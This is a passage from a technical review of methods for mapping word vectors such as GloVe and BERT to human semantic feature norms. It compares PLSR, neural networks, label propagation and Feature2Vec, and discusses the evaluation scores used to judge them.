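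Johns and Jones also proposed a two-step version. The first step predicts features for a large set of words that nobody has described, and the second step includes these words in the sum, with a new λ. Silberer and Lapata (2012), in *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation*, reimplemented this version with the original settings, λ = 3 for the first step and λ = 13 for the second. They note that the method generalises a simpler one, which averages the feature rows of the k most similar known words. Rosenfeld and Erk compared the two versions and found that the second step brought essentially no improvement.

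The method's main weakness is that it uses the same similarities for every feature. When it predicts the features of *cucumber*, it gives *carrot* the same weight for *is orange* as for *is a vegetable*. Some directions in the vector space may encode colour and others category, but a single cosine can't separate them.

### Partial least squares regression

A regression can give each entry of the vector a different weight for each feature, but that is too many weights to learn from so few words.

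Partial least squares regression (PLSR) gets around this by passing everything through k shared dimensions, where k is usually between 20 and 300. It starts from the table X of word vectors and the table Y of norms, with the mean of each column subtracted, and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a weighted sum of the vector entries and a weighted sum of the features whose covariance over the training words is as large as possible. Each word now has a score on the vector side and a score on the feature side.
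2. It removes from both tables what the vector-side score accounts for, and looks for the next pair of weighted sums in what remains.
3. After k rounds, it collects the vector-side scores in a table T and the feature-side scores in a table U, each with one row per word and k columns.
4. It fits a linear regression that predicts U from T.

In Rosenfeld and Erk's notation, X = TPᵀ, Y = UQᵀ and U = Tβ, and the prediction for a new vector x is

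f(x) = xPβQᵀ

Multiplying x by P turns its several hundred entries into k scores. β converts these into k scores on the feature side, and Qᵀ expands them into a predicted value for each of the m features. (With a small k, the factorisations of X and Y are only approximate, and a final step adds the column means back.)

One of the shared dimensions might roughly separate animals from manufactured objects. It would have positive weights for *is an animal*, *has legs* and *has fur*, and a negative weight for *made of metal*. A word's position on this dimension affects the predictions for all of these features, so data on every animal in the norms helps predict *has fur*. With 300-number vectors, the 2,526 McRae features and k = 50, the three matrices contain about 144,000 numbers, compared with 758,000 weights in an unrestricted linear mapping.

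PLSR is also less likely to fit chance correlations, because it maximises covariance. The covariance of two scores is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, so PLSR favours directions along which the word vectors vary a lot. With hundreds of dimensions and a few hundred words, some direction with little variance will always correlate with a feature in the training set by chance, but it contributes little covariance. Correlated vector entries, which make ordinary regression weights unstable, are combined into the same score.

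Făgărășan and colleagues, who introduced PLSR for feature prediction, took the idea of a linear mapping from machine translation, where researchers had used one to connect the vector spaces of two languages. They set k to 50 and found the predictions too coarse. Their predicted vector for *jar* lay closest to *bucket*, *strainer*, *pot* and *spatula*, and the one for *jeans* to *shawl*, *shirt*, *blouse* and *sweater*. They suspect that the norms have too few features that distinguish such words, such as having a lid, which usually distinguishes a jar from a bucket. The method probably adds to the problem. A feature that few words share contributes little to the total covariance, so the shared dimensions mostly reflect broad categories.

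### One regression per feature, and what to do with zeros

Support vector regression fits each feature separately. Its prediction for a vector x is

g(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum is over the training words and K measures the similarity between x and the vector xᵢ of a training word. The formula closely resembles that of Johns and Jones, except that in theirs the aᵢ are simply the known counts. Here the fitting procedure chooses them, so similarity to a training word can also count against a feature. A setting called ε defines how large an error may be before it costs anything, and another, C, limits the size of the aᵢ. Because the regression for *has fur* ignores the counts for *is an animal*, the method can't pool evidence across features as PLSR does.

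In the simplest case, K is the dot product of the two vectors. Rosenfeld and Erk also tried the cosine because it tends to be high for words of the same kind, such as two birds, which share many features. They made the same change to PLSR, which can compute its scores from a table of dot products between all pairs of training words, by replacing the dot products with cosines. Since a cosine is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, this amounts to giving all word vectors the same length before fitting a linear mapping. Using the cosine improved PLSR on all four of their datasets, but the results for support vector regression were mixed.

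Rosenfeld and Erk also changed the norms themselves. In sparse norms, a feature that one participant in 20 listed has a value of 0.05, which is very close to the zero of a feature that nobody listed, so confusing the two adds little to a regression's error. They replaced every zero with minus the average of the positive values. If that average were 0.2, the gap between the two features would grow from 0.05 to 0.25, and the squared error from confusing them would be 25 times as large. The shift mostly helped to rank listed features above unlisted ones, though it roughly halved the ranking score of ordinary PLSR on the McRae norms. It makes no sense for the Johns and Jones method, in which the negative values would accumulate in the sum.

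This success is odd because the shift treats the zero for *has teeth* in the row for *cat* as evidence that cats lack teeth. The standard scores measure how well a mapping predicts what people mention, whether or not this matches what is true. The shift may therefore be a poor choice for predicting true features, even where it raises the score.

### Neural networks

PLSR, like support vector regression with the dot product, predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer can also learn curved relationships:

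h = tanh(W₁x + b₁)
ŷ = W₂h + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the word vector x into k numbers, the constants b₁ shift them, and the function tanh maps each to a value between −1 and 1. W₂ and b₂ then turn these k hidden values into predictions for all the features. Training starts from random weights. It repeatedly computes predictions for some training words, measures the squared error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error.

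With k = 25 and BERT-base vectors, a network for the McRae norms has about 85,000 weights. Herasimchyk and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.0001. Chronis and colleagues tried 30 and 50 passes, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, and hidden layers of 50, 100 and 300 units. They also varied the rate of *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training so that its predictions don't depend too heavily on any of them. Using a network therefore involves several more choices than using PLSR, where k is the only important one, and the network's result also depends on its random starting weights.

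Li and Summers-Stay (2019), in *Mapping Distributional Semantics to Property Norms with Deep Neural Networks*, used a much larger network, with three hidden layers of 800, 1,500 and 2,000 units. It has about 9.5 million weights and was trained on 400 words. A final softmax step makes the predictions positive and scales them to add up to 1, so each one estimates a feature's share of everything people would say about the word. They argue that linearity is a strong assumption, and that several layers generalise better than a single very wide one.

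With a dropout rate of 0.5, this network predicted the McRae features better than PLSR and better than averaging the nearest 5 or 10 words. Without dropout, it did clearly worse. Li and Summers-Stay credit the network's advantage to its ability to model nonlinear relationships, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the network also differed from PLSR in its dropout, softmax output and loss function. A linear model with the same output and dropout would have separated these explanations.

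### Spreading features through a graph

Label propagation also copies features from similar words, but it repeats the copying until the predictions stop changing. It uses a graph that connects each word to its nearest neighbours in vector space. The graph includes many words that nobody has described, and features can spread through these to the word whose features are being predicted.

Rosenfeld and Erk use a version named modified adsorption, from Talukdar and Crammer (2009), in *New Regularized Algorithms for Transductive Learning*. Its predecessor, adsorption, is easiest to understand as a random walk. The walk starts at the word v whose features are wanted, and at every word it reaches, one of three things happens:

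- *Inject*: the walk stops and returns the features that people listed for the word. This can't happen at an undescribed word.
- *Continue*: the walk moves on to a neighbour, with closer neighbours more likely if the graph gives them larger weights.
- *Abandon*: the walk stops and returns no features.

The prediction is the average result over all possible walks, which satisfies

ŷ_v = p_inj · y_v + p_cont · Σ_u Pr(u | v) · ŷ_u

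Here y_v is the listed value of a feature for v, ŷ_v is its predicted value, and Pr(u | v) is the probability of moving from v to its neighbour u. Abandoned walks add zero.

Suppose *dog* and *wolf* are both undescribed. *Dog* has the neighbours *cat* and *wolf*, and *wolf* has the neighbours *dog* and *fox*. People listed *has fur* 22 times for *cat* and 20 times for *fox*, and walks that reach those words always stop there. At *dog* and *wolf*, walks continue with probability 0.9. The first round gives *dog* a value of 0.9 × 22 / 2 = 9.9 and *wolf* a value of 0.9 × 20 / 2 = 9.0. In the second round, each word also receives 0.45 times the other's first-round value, which raises the values to about 14.0 and 13.5. After further rounds, they settle at about 17.5 and 16.9. The value for *dog* therefore depends partly on the count for *fox*, although the two words are not neighbours in the graph.

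Talukdar and Crammer set the three probabilities according to how widely a word's connection weights are spread across its neighbours. For an undescribed word with n equally weighted neighbours, the walk continues with probability p_cont = log 2 / log(2 + n), and otherwise stops. This probability is 0.63 for one neighbour and 0.28 for ten. Words with many neighbours therefore pass on little, which keeps a vague word that resembles many others from spreading features widely. At a described word with ten equally weighted neighbours, the walk returns the listed features with probability 0.80 and continues with probability 0.20.

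They also proved that the original algorithm does not minimise any smooth error function. Their modification starts from such a function instead. For each feature, it minimises

μ_inj Σ_v p_inj(v) (ŷ_v − y_v)² + μ_cont Σ_{v,u} p_cont(v) W_vu (ŷ_v − ŷ_u)² + μ_abnd Σ_v ŷ_v²

where W_vu is the weight of the connection between v and u. The inject term keeps predictions for described words close to their listed values. The continue term makes connected words similar, and the abandon term pulls every prediction towards zero, so that a word keeps only the features for which there is evidence. The researcher sets the importance of each term through the μ's. In practice, an algorithm repeatedly replaces each word's values with a weighted average of its listed values, its neighbours' current values and zero. Talukdar and Crammer show that this always settles down if μ_abnd is positive.

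Rosenfeld and Erk added 4,161 common English words to the graph and tried several ways of building it. The simplest connects each word to its nearest 1, 5, 10 or 20 words with equal weights. Another combines graphs of different sizes, halving the weight at each larger size. With graphs of 1, 5 and 10 neighbours, the nearest word has a weight of 1, the second to fifth nearest each have 0.43, and the sixth to tenth each have 0.14. This decaying version, combined with the shifted zeros, gave the best ranking of features in the sparse norms. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest that averaging over neighbours helps fill in features that participants forgot to mention, whereas PLSR and support vector regression treat each zero as correct.

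Like Johns and Jones's method, label propagation uses the same similarities for every feature. It also produces no formula that can be applied to a new vector, so the researcher has to either add the new word to the graph and rerun the algorithm or copy the features of the nearest word already in the graph. Chronis and colleagues copied the nearest word's features for individual uses of words and often got the same features for different senses of a word.

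### Placing features among the words

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, reverse the direction of the mapping. Instead of computing features from a word vector, they give every feature a vector in the same space as the words. They keep 300-number GloVe vectors for the words fixed and train the feature vectors with the skip-gram objective of word2vec, in which features take the place of neighbouring words:

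log σ(v_f · v_w) + (1/20) Σ log σ(−v_g · v_w)

Here f is a feature that people listed for the word w, and the sum is over 20 randomly drawn features g that they didn't list. Training moves the vector of *has fur* towards *cat* and away from words such as *truck*. The factor of 1/20 keeps the random features from outweighing the real one, and drawing new random features after each pass through the data varies the negative examples. To predict the features of a new word, Derby and colleagues rank all feature vectors by their cosine with the word's vector.

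Despite the new picture, this is closer to ordinary regression than it looks. Because the word vectors never change, the objective splits into a separate problem for each feature, and the 300 numbers of v_f are simply the weights of a logistic regression that predicts whether people list f. Feature2Vec therefore has as many weights as an unrestricted linear mapping and, unlike PLSR, no shared dimensions to limit them. It fits the training words very closely. For a word with K listed features, Derby and colleagues took the K highest-ranked predictions and counted how many of them people had listed:

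| Method | McRae, training words | McRae, held-out words | CSLB, training words | CSLB, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLSR, k = 50 | 49.5% | 31.7% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| PLSR, k = 120 | 68.7% | 33.0% | 65.4% | 40.7% |
| Feature2Vec | 90.7% | 35.3% | 90.3% | 44.3% |

Feature2Vec scores far higher on training words than on held-out words, yet it also has the best held-out scores. Training scores are therefore almost useless for predicting how a method will perform on new words, and a large gap between the two scores doesn't by itself show that a method is too flexible.

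A shared space also lets researchers find a word from its features. Derby and colleagues suggest building a vector for *unicorn* by averaging the vectors for a horse's features and for *is white*, *has a horn* and *is fantastical*. When they built vectors for held-out McRae words this way, the correct word was among the five nearest 35 percent of the time, but was the nearest only 5 percent of the time.

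### How many shared dimensions to use

In PLSR and in a network with one hidden layer, the number of dimensions k controls how much detail the mapping can learn. With k = 1, words can differ only in how much of a single feature profile they get. Raising k lets the mapping distinguish birds from mammals and later gulls from geese, but eventually the extra dimensions fit quirks specific to the training words. This overfitting usually appears as error that keeps falling on the training words while rising on held-out words.

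Făgărășan and colleagues used 50 dimensions, Rosenfeld and Erk searched from 25 to 200, and Chronis and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that most such values are too high. They found that mean squared error on held-out words was lowest with 25 dimensions for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. Buchanan probably supports the most because it has about eight times as many words as either of the others.

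Their own figures for PLSR show that the harm depends on the measure. In the table below, the ranking score for the sparse norms is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of the top ten predictions that people had listed with the proportion of listed features that appear in those ten. For Binder, the ranking score is the rank correlation between predicted and real ratings.

| Norms | k | Ranking, training words | Ranking, held-out words | Squared error, training words | Squared error, held-out words |
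|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| McRae | 300 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Buchanan | 80 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Buchanan | 300 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 2.68 |
| Binder | 20 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Binder | 50 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

On the McRae norms, using 300 dimensions makes squared error on held-out words much worse but hardly changes which features rank highest. On Buchanan, the larger k is worse by squared error and better by F1. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat squared error as the more direct sign of overfitting because F1 can stay stable while it happens. That is reasonable for detecting memorisation, but they also call squared error unsuitable for judging whether a mapping has predicted the correct features, since it can be large even when the ranking is right. In sparse norms, it mostly measures how close to zero the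 predictions are for the empty cells, which make up 99.5 percent or more of the total. The earlier choices of k were therefore not really a mistake for someone who wants a list of likely features. Derby and colleagues also found 120 dimensions better than 50 on both of their datasets.

The exact optima may not hold for other vectors either, because Herasimchyk and colleagues used vectors from BERT's layer 0, and a different layer or model could support more dimensions or fewer. They also chose the best k using the same held-out words on which they report their results, which makes those results slightly too favourable. Rosenfeld and Erk avoided this by setting aside one of the nine training parts to choose their settings, and Chronis and colleagues set aside a tenth of the words.

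### Whether PLSR and networks are really different

Chronis and colleagues recommend PLSR for the McRae and Buchanan norms and a neural network for Binder. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that the two methods are nearly equivalent, and that the differences in earlier work mostly come from badly chosen values of k.

Their argument rests on a third method, reduced-rank regression. This is a linear regression that predicts Y as XB, where the table of weights B must have a rank of at most k. That means B is the product of two narrower tables:

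B = AC, where A has d rows and k columns, and C has k rows and m columns

So the d entries of a word vector again pass through k numbers. Removing tanh from the network and ignoring its constants leaves ŷ = W₂W₁x, which has this form. If both methods also minimise the squared error, they have the same best solution. PLSR predicts with PβQᵀ, which also passes the word vector through k numbers. Since tanh is almost linear near zero, a network whose hidden values stay small behaves much like a linear one.

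The equivalence is exact only between the linear network and reduced-rank regression. PLSR chooses its dimensions by covariance, which matters a great deal for small datasets. BERT-base vectors have 768 entries, and ten-fold cross-validation on the McRae norms leaves only about 487 training words, so some weighted sum of the entries can match any set of scores on those words perfectly. Reduced-rank regression without further limits would therefore overfit the McRae norms even at k = 25. PLSR largely avoids this because it favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot, and a network avoids it if training stops early enough. Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure limits the network in this way. The two methods' similar results therefore depend on their different safeguards working about equally well, which the shared formula doesn't guarantee.

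In the experiments, the safeguards worked about equally well. With the same k, PLSR outperformed the network by 0.01 to 0.03 on all three norms. The claim that both methods have the same optimal k is less well supported. On Binder, enlarging the network's hidden layer from 20 to 50 units lowered its squared error on held-out words from 0.99 to about 0.9, while the same increase in k slightly raised PLSR's error.

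For the sparse norms, the two positions are easy to reconcile. Chronis and colleagues found PLSR only slightly better than the network on McRae, and clearly better on Buchanan only when they trained it on several vectors per word. Herasimchyk and colleagues found PLSR slightly better on both. PLSR is also easier to tune, so it is a sensible default even if the two methods perform almost equally well.

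The Binder results are harder to reconcile. Chronis and colleagues report a squared error of 2.32 for PLSR and 0.82 for the network, or typical errors of about 1.5 and 0.9 points on the 0-to-6 scale. Herasimchyk and colleagues got 0.86 with PLSR, close to the result Chronis and colleagues got with the network. Too large a k could explain part of the difference between the PLSR results, since Chronis and colleagues searched values from 50 up, including some above the number of Binder features, where the limit on rank has no effect. But k = 50 was among their options, and Herasimchyk and colleagues found that going from 20 to 50 raised the error by only 0.02.

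The word vectors probably don't explain the high PLSR error either. Chronis and colleagues got nearly the same PLSR error with GloVe as with BERT (2.37 and 2.32), while their network did clearly better with BERT. This suggests that something in the PLSR setup, such as the scaling of the ratings or the choice of k, kept the error high with both. They based their advice on tests with single uses of words, not on these errors. For Binder, they tested how well differences in the predicted features matched differences between word senses, and the network did only slightly better than PLSR (correlations of 0.30 and 0.28). Neither result shows that dense norms need a nonlinear method, so PLSR with about 20 dimensions is also worth trying for predicting Binder ratings.

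## How closely predicted features match human ones

For a concrete noun outside the training set, about four of a good mapping's ten strongest predictions are features that people listed. Some of the other six are wrong, and some are true features that too few people mentioned. The usual scores count both as errors, so a score near 0.35, typical for the McRae norms, is hard to interpret.

### Scoring a ranked list

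For sparse norms, the most common score is mean average precision (MAP). To compute it for one word, researchers sort all features by predicted value and go down the list. At each feature that people listed, they note what share of the predictions so far people had listed. The word's average precision is

AP = (1/R) Σ P(r)

where R is the number of features people listed for the word, the sum is over the ranks r at which one of them appears, and P(r) is the share of the first r predictions that people had listed. MAP is the mean of AP over all test words.

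Făgărășan and colleagues show the top predictions for *seaweed*:

| Rank | Predicted feature | Did people list it? | P(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is edible | yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | lives in water | no | |
| 3 | is green | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | swims | no | |
| 5 | is small | no | |

Suppose people listed ten features for seaweed, and the model ranks two of them first and third and the other eight so low that they add almost nothing to the score. The average precision is then (1 + 0.67) / 10 = 0.17. If the norms also included the model's second prediction, *lives in water*, which is true of seaweed, there would be eleven listed features and the first three predictions would all be correct. The average precision would then be 3/11 = 0.27. A single feature missing from the norms can therefore lower a word's score by more than a third.

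MAP depends only on the order of the features and on whether people listed them, so a feature that 25 people mentioned counts the same as one that five people mentioned.

Features that belong to no training word also lower MAP, because no mapping can predict them. Făgărășan and colleagues' experiment had about 475 such features. The 138 test words have about 1,850 listed features in total, so at least a quarter of these entries were impossible to predict. A mapping that ranked all the others perfectly would have scored about 0.75.

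Three related scores look only at the top of the list:

- **MAP@k**, which Chronis and colleagues use, stops after k predictions, where k is the number of features people listed for that word.
- **Overlap**, which Derby and colleagues use, is the share of those k predictions that people had listed, in any order.
- **F1@10**, which Herasimchyk and colleagues use, combines the share of correct features in the top ten (precision) with the share of listed features found there (recall). If c of the ten are correct, it equals 2c / (10 + R).

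In the seaweed example, overlap and F1@10 would both be 0.20, compared with 0.17 for MAP@k. The maximum F1@10 also depends on how many features are listed for a word. It is 0.75 for a word with 6 features and 0.56 for a word with 26.

### Correlation, squared error and retrieval

Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the predicted ranking of a word's features with the real one. It suits dense norms, in which almost every feature has its own rating, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted ratings are too high or too low overall. A mapping that uses no information about the word can also get some correlation if features such as *Vision* have higher ratings than *Pain* for most words.

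For sparse norms, Spearman's correlation is misleading. Herasimchyk and colleagues object that most entries are zeros and so have no real rank. A short calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose a mapping gives each of the 2,526 McRae features a different value and puts a word's 13 listed features at the very top. This ranking could hardly be better, but its correlation with the norms is only about 0.12. The other 2,513 features are all tied at zero in the norms, while the mapping puts them in some arbitrary order. (The maximum is roughly √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of features that people listed for the word.)

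This probably explains why label propagation does so well by Spearman correlation in Rosenfeld and Erk. On the McRae norms, the version with a single nearest-neighbour graph scores 0.281, compared with 0.077 for linear PLSR and 0.114 for the Johns and Jones method. A score of 0.281 is far above what any mapping without ties could achieve. Label propagation can leave thousands of features tied, because none of the word's near neighbours has them, and this matches the ties in the norms. Rosenfeld and Erk instead credit its use of extra words combined with a few very similar neighbours. By MAP, the same version scores 0.343, slightly below the best version of PLSR.

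Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and real values. It is easy to interpret on the Binder norms, since its square root is a typical error in rating points. On sparse norms, a mapping can get a low error by predicting zero almost everywhere. If every feature listed for a concept in the McRae norms had been named by 10 participants, predicting zero in every cell would give a mean squared error of about 0.5, or a typical error of less than one participant.

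Retrieval tests whether a word can be identified from its whole predicted row. Researchers compare that row with the real rows of many words and check whether the right word's row is among the most similar. Făgărășan and colleagues found the right word among the 20 nearest for 44 to 50 percent of their test words, depending on the vectors, compared with 3.7 percent by chance, but it ranked first for less than 4 percent. The mapping often got close to the right word but rarely picked it out, which fits their complaint that the predictions were too coarse.

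Retrieval can improve a lot while the overlap between the top predicted features and the human ones barely changes. When Derby and colleagues raised the number of PLSR dimensions from 50 to 120 on the McRae norms, the share of cases with the right word among the five nearest rose from 14 to 26 percent, but the overlap rose by little more than one percentage point. The extra dimensions apparently helped to tell similar words apart through features further down the ranking. A higher MAP can also come with worse retrieval. Among Făgărășan and colleagues' text vectors, compressed counts had the highest MAP (0.37), but uncompressed raw counts, with a MAP of 0.30, put the right word among the ten nearest more often.

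Herasimchyk and colleagues use a variant called neighbourhood accuracy, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the real norms that are also among the ten nearest to its predicted feature vector. They report 0.37 for McRae and 0.18 for Buchanan. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions, because Buchanan has about eight times as many words from which the ten neighbours are drawn.

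### Results on the McRae norms

The McRae norms are the nearest thing the field has to a common test. The main results on held-out words are these:

| Study | Word vectors | Test design | Mapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Făgărășan and colleagues | compressed counts | 400 training words, 138 test words | PLSR | MAP 0.37 |
| Rosenfeld and Erk | compressed counts | ten-fold, 491 words | commonest features | MAP 0.108 |
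| | | | linear PLSR | MAP 0.317 |
| | | | Johns and Jones | MAP 0.327 |
| | | | best label propagation | MAP 0.361 |
| Chronis and colleagues | GloVe | ten-fold | PLSR | MAP@k 0.33 |
| | BERT, one vector per word | ten-fold | PLSR | MAP@k 0.34 |
| Derby and colleagues | GloVe | 400 training words, 141 test words | Feature2Vec | overlap 0.353 |
| Li and Summers-Stay | word2vec | 400 training words, 138 test words | PLSR | precision 0.38, recall 0.29 |
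| | | | neural network | precision 0.42, recall 0.32 |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues | BERT, layer 0 | ten-fold | PLSR | F1@10 0.25 |

The row for the most common features is the frequency baseline. It ranks features by how many training words have them and gives every test word the same list, with features such as *made of metal* at the top. It reaches a MAP of 0.108 without any information about the test word, so the word vectors and the mapping contribute about 0.25 of the 0.361 MAP.

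None of the other studies in the table includes this baseline. Herasimchyk and colleagues compare their mapping with one trained on random numbers, which scores 0.01. That score is much easier to beat because such a mapping can't learn which features are common. Part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.25 therefore exists only because some features are more common than others.

The differences between good methods are small. Rosenfeld and Erk report that label propagation significantly beats the next-best method, but its score of 0.361 is only slightly above the 0.353 of the best version of PLSR, which uses cosines and shifted zeros. Johns and Jones's simple weighted sum does better than linear PLSR.

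Li and Summers-Stay, in *Mapping Distributional Semantics to Property Norms with Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite order for similar methods. With their best PLSR setting, an average of 3.8 of the top ten features were correct, compared with 3.6 when they averaged the features of the nearest five or ten words. Their neural network averaged 4.2. They also varied the size of word2vec's context window. The network's precision was 42.5 percent with one word on each side and 41.2 percent with ten. Narrow windows seem to help, but the gain is only about one extra correct feature for every eight words.

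### Why the scores can't be lined up

The values 0.37, 0.34 and 0.353 in the table come from three different scores, so they don't show that PLSR with count vectors from 2015 still performs best. Chronis and colleagues compare their 0.34 with Rosenfeld and Erk's 0.36 and call both MAP@k, although Rosenfeld and Erk describe ordinary MAP. For the same predictions, ordinary MAP is at least as high as MAP@k, because listed features that come after the cut-off still add a little.

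The choice of test words also affects the score, and Făgărășan and colleagues used only one random split. Average precision in Rosenfeld and Erk's examples ranges from 0.05 for *dandelion* to 0.46 for *eggplant*, so a standard deviation of about 0.2 between words is plausible. A mean over 138 words would then have a standard error of about 0.017, and differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between studies could easily come from the choice of test words. The 0.37 is also the best of four results on the same test words. The other three vector types scored 0.29 or 0.30.

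Results can differ a lot even with the same norms and the same mapping. The precision and recall that Li and Summers-Stay report for PLSR correspond to an F1@10 of about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for Herasimchyk and colleagues. Neither the number of PLSR dimensions nor the amount of training data is likely to explain the gap, since Herasimchyk and colleagues got almost the same F1 with 25 and 300 dimensions and trained on more words. The most likely cause is that they used BERT's layer 0 vectors. They also give 0.27 as a ceiling for PLSR on these norms, but Li and Summers-Stay's higher score shows that this can't be a general limit on what PLSR can achieve.

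Comparisons are safest within one study, where the words, norms and scoring stay the same. In the study by Chronis and colleagues, GloVe and BERT performed almost equally well on the McRae norms with every mapping tried. BERT scored 0.01 higher than GloVe with PLSR, and 0.02 higher with the neural network and with label propagation.

### Results on other sparse norms

On the Buchanan norms, the choice of vectors seems to matter more. These are Chronis and colleagues' MAP@k scores:

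| Mapping | GloVe | BERT, one vector per word | BERT, five vectors per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLSR | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Label propagation | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Chronis and colleagues nevertheless write that BERT models do not improve over GloVe on these norms, but according to their own table, that is true only of the neural network. The table is probably the better guide because it is more specific, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. GloVe does better with the other two mappings than with PLSR, so the difference between the best BERT score and the best GloVe score is 0.11, smaller than the 0.14 difference under PLSR. With one vector per word, it is only 0.04.

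A real advantage for BERT on these norms is plausible, because verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns tend to have more varied uses than the names of objects, and five vectors can keep some of those uses apart. But 0.37 is hard to judge because Chronis and colleagues don't report a frequency baseline. Splitting answers into single words makes common features more common, so the baseline could well be higher than for McRae. Rosenfeld and Erk's frequency baseline is higher for the Vinson and Vigliocco norms, which also use short, general features, than for McRae. It gets a MAP of 0.174 on the Vinson and Vigliocco norms. Their best label propagation gets 0.392, compared with 0.361 for McRae, but the improvement over the baseline is smaller.

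The choice of norms can affect a score more than most changes of method do. With the same mapping and vectors, Derby and colleagues got an overlap nine percentage points higher on the CSLB norms than on the McRae norms. They trained on 500 words for CSLB and 400 for McRae, and the CSLB list has more closely related words, so a held-out word is more likely to share its features with a training word.

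### True features that count as errors

On the McRae norms, between a third and two fifths of the top predictions are correct, whether they come from count vectors, word2vec, GloVe or BERT. These vectors may all lack the same information, or the norms may omit so many true features that better vectors don't score higher.

Human norms also often leave out features that apply to a concept. Rosenfeld and Erk point out that *has a tail* is listed for *squirrel* and *zebra* but not for *tiger*. In the Vinson and Vigliocco norms, their method predicted *ride*, *metal* and *child* for the verb *pedal*, and all three counted as errors. It missed features including *exercise*, *travel* and *balance*. Rosenfeld and Erk see no clear difference in quality between the predicted and missed features, and conclude that the low score for *pedal* (0.229) reflects which features a few participants happened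 to write down.

Not every error is of this kind. Li and Summers-Stay list their network's top five predictions for eight test words, and 11 of the 40 are not in the norms. Four of the 11 are plainly true: a walrus has a tail, and a platypus has a tail, has four legs and is brown. The other seven are worse. The network predicted that a bracelet is worn around the neck and that a spatula is used for eating. For *doll*, it predicted *is small*, *is soft*, *is white*, *is comfortable* and *is large*, and missed *a toy* and *used for playing*.

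If four in eleven were typical, a mapping with four listed features in its top ten would have about two more true ones, for a total of about six. This is a rough guess based on eight words that the researchers chose as illustrations. Still, it suggests that the norms omit a good part of the mapping's correct predictions, and that many of its other predictions are real mistakes.

The obvious test is to show people the predicted features and ask which are true, but none of the studies in the McRae table did this. Derby and colleagues propose something close to it, in which people check the most confident predictions, the researchers add the confirmed ones to the norms, and the mapping learns from the enlarged set. They suggest it as a cheaper way to extend norms, but it would also show how many of the predictions counted as errors are correct.

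Rosenfeld and Erk offer indirect evidence from two datasets in which a zero really means a feature doesn't apply. One comes from the General Inquirer, a dictionary that assigns words to 181 categories such as *political* and *positive*. The other comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, with *lime* under *fruit*, for example. The best MAP was 0.581 on the first and 0.514 on the second, well above the 0.361 for McRae.

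However, the frequency baselines are also higher, at 0.215 and 0.303. The improvement over the baseline is 0.37 for the General Inquirer, 0.25 for McRae and 0.21 for WordNet, so only the General Inquirer supports the idea that reliable zeros raise scores. But it also has 17 times as many words as McRae and far fewer features, and either difference could explain its larger improvement.

Another approach avoids the norms' zeros altogether. Făgărășan and colleagues predicted features for 485 nouns outside the norms, computed how similar the words' predicted features were, and compared the results with people's ratings of how related the words are. The best correlation was 0.71, close to the 0.75 that the original word2vec vectors achieve without any mapping. The predicted features therefore keep most of the vectors' information about relatedness but add none. The 0.71 came from word2vec, whose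 MAP of 0.29 was among the lowest in the same paper, so predictions with a low MAP can still agree well with human judgments of another kind.

### How far people agree with one another

A mapping trained on one group's answers can't be expected to match another group's perfectly, because people's answers also differ. Even when Suresh and colleagues asked about features directly, at least one person disagreed with the others on roughly 40 percent of the concept-feature pairs. Each pair had at least five judgments, so some of these disagreements may have been a single person against four or more.

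Free listing should vary even more, because participants must also think of the feature. The McRae and CSLB norms differ although people did nearly the same task, so comparing them could provide the human benchmark that the field lacks. For the words the two sets share, researchers could match the wording of the features, treat the CSLB counts as predictions, and score them against the McRae rows with MAP. A mapping's MAP of 0.36 would look rather good if the CSLB counts scored 0.5, but poor if they scored 0.9. None of the studies in the McRae table reports such a figure.

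The right standard depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to know what participants would write should count *has a tail* as an error for *tiger*, since participants didn't write it. For this purpose, the other group of people is the right comparison, and the mapping has to predict the gaps in the norms too. Someone who wants to know whether the vectors reflect the features of tigers needs norms without gaps.

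### Fuller norms and newer models

In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) used GPT-4o to make feature norms for 1,854 objects. They removed McRae features that occur with fewer than five words, merged features with nearly the same meaning, such as *used by soldiers* and *used by the army*, and kept 278. They then asked GPT-4o whether each feature is a common trait of each object. For ten features they checked, GPT-4o confirmed between 94 and 100 percent of the feature-object pairs that people had listed.

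The number of objects that taste good rose from 28 to 335, and the number that lay eggs from 39 to 83. These increases don't measure the gaps in the original norms, because the new list has more than three times as many objects. The check shows that GPT-4o rarely rejects features that people listed, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o accepts features that people would reject.

For each feature, Oneata and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a word has the feature, and tested it on held-out words in repeated five-fold cross-validation. They computed F1 separately for each feature, over all test words, and subtracted the F1 expected from guessing at the feature's overall frequency. The results for models trained on text were as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100:

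| Vectors | F1 above chance |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 39.1 |
| FastText | 40.2 |
| DeBERTa v3 | 45.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 49.8 |

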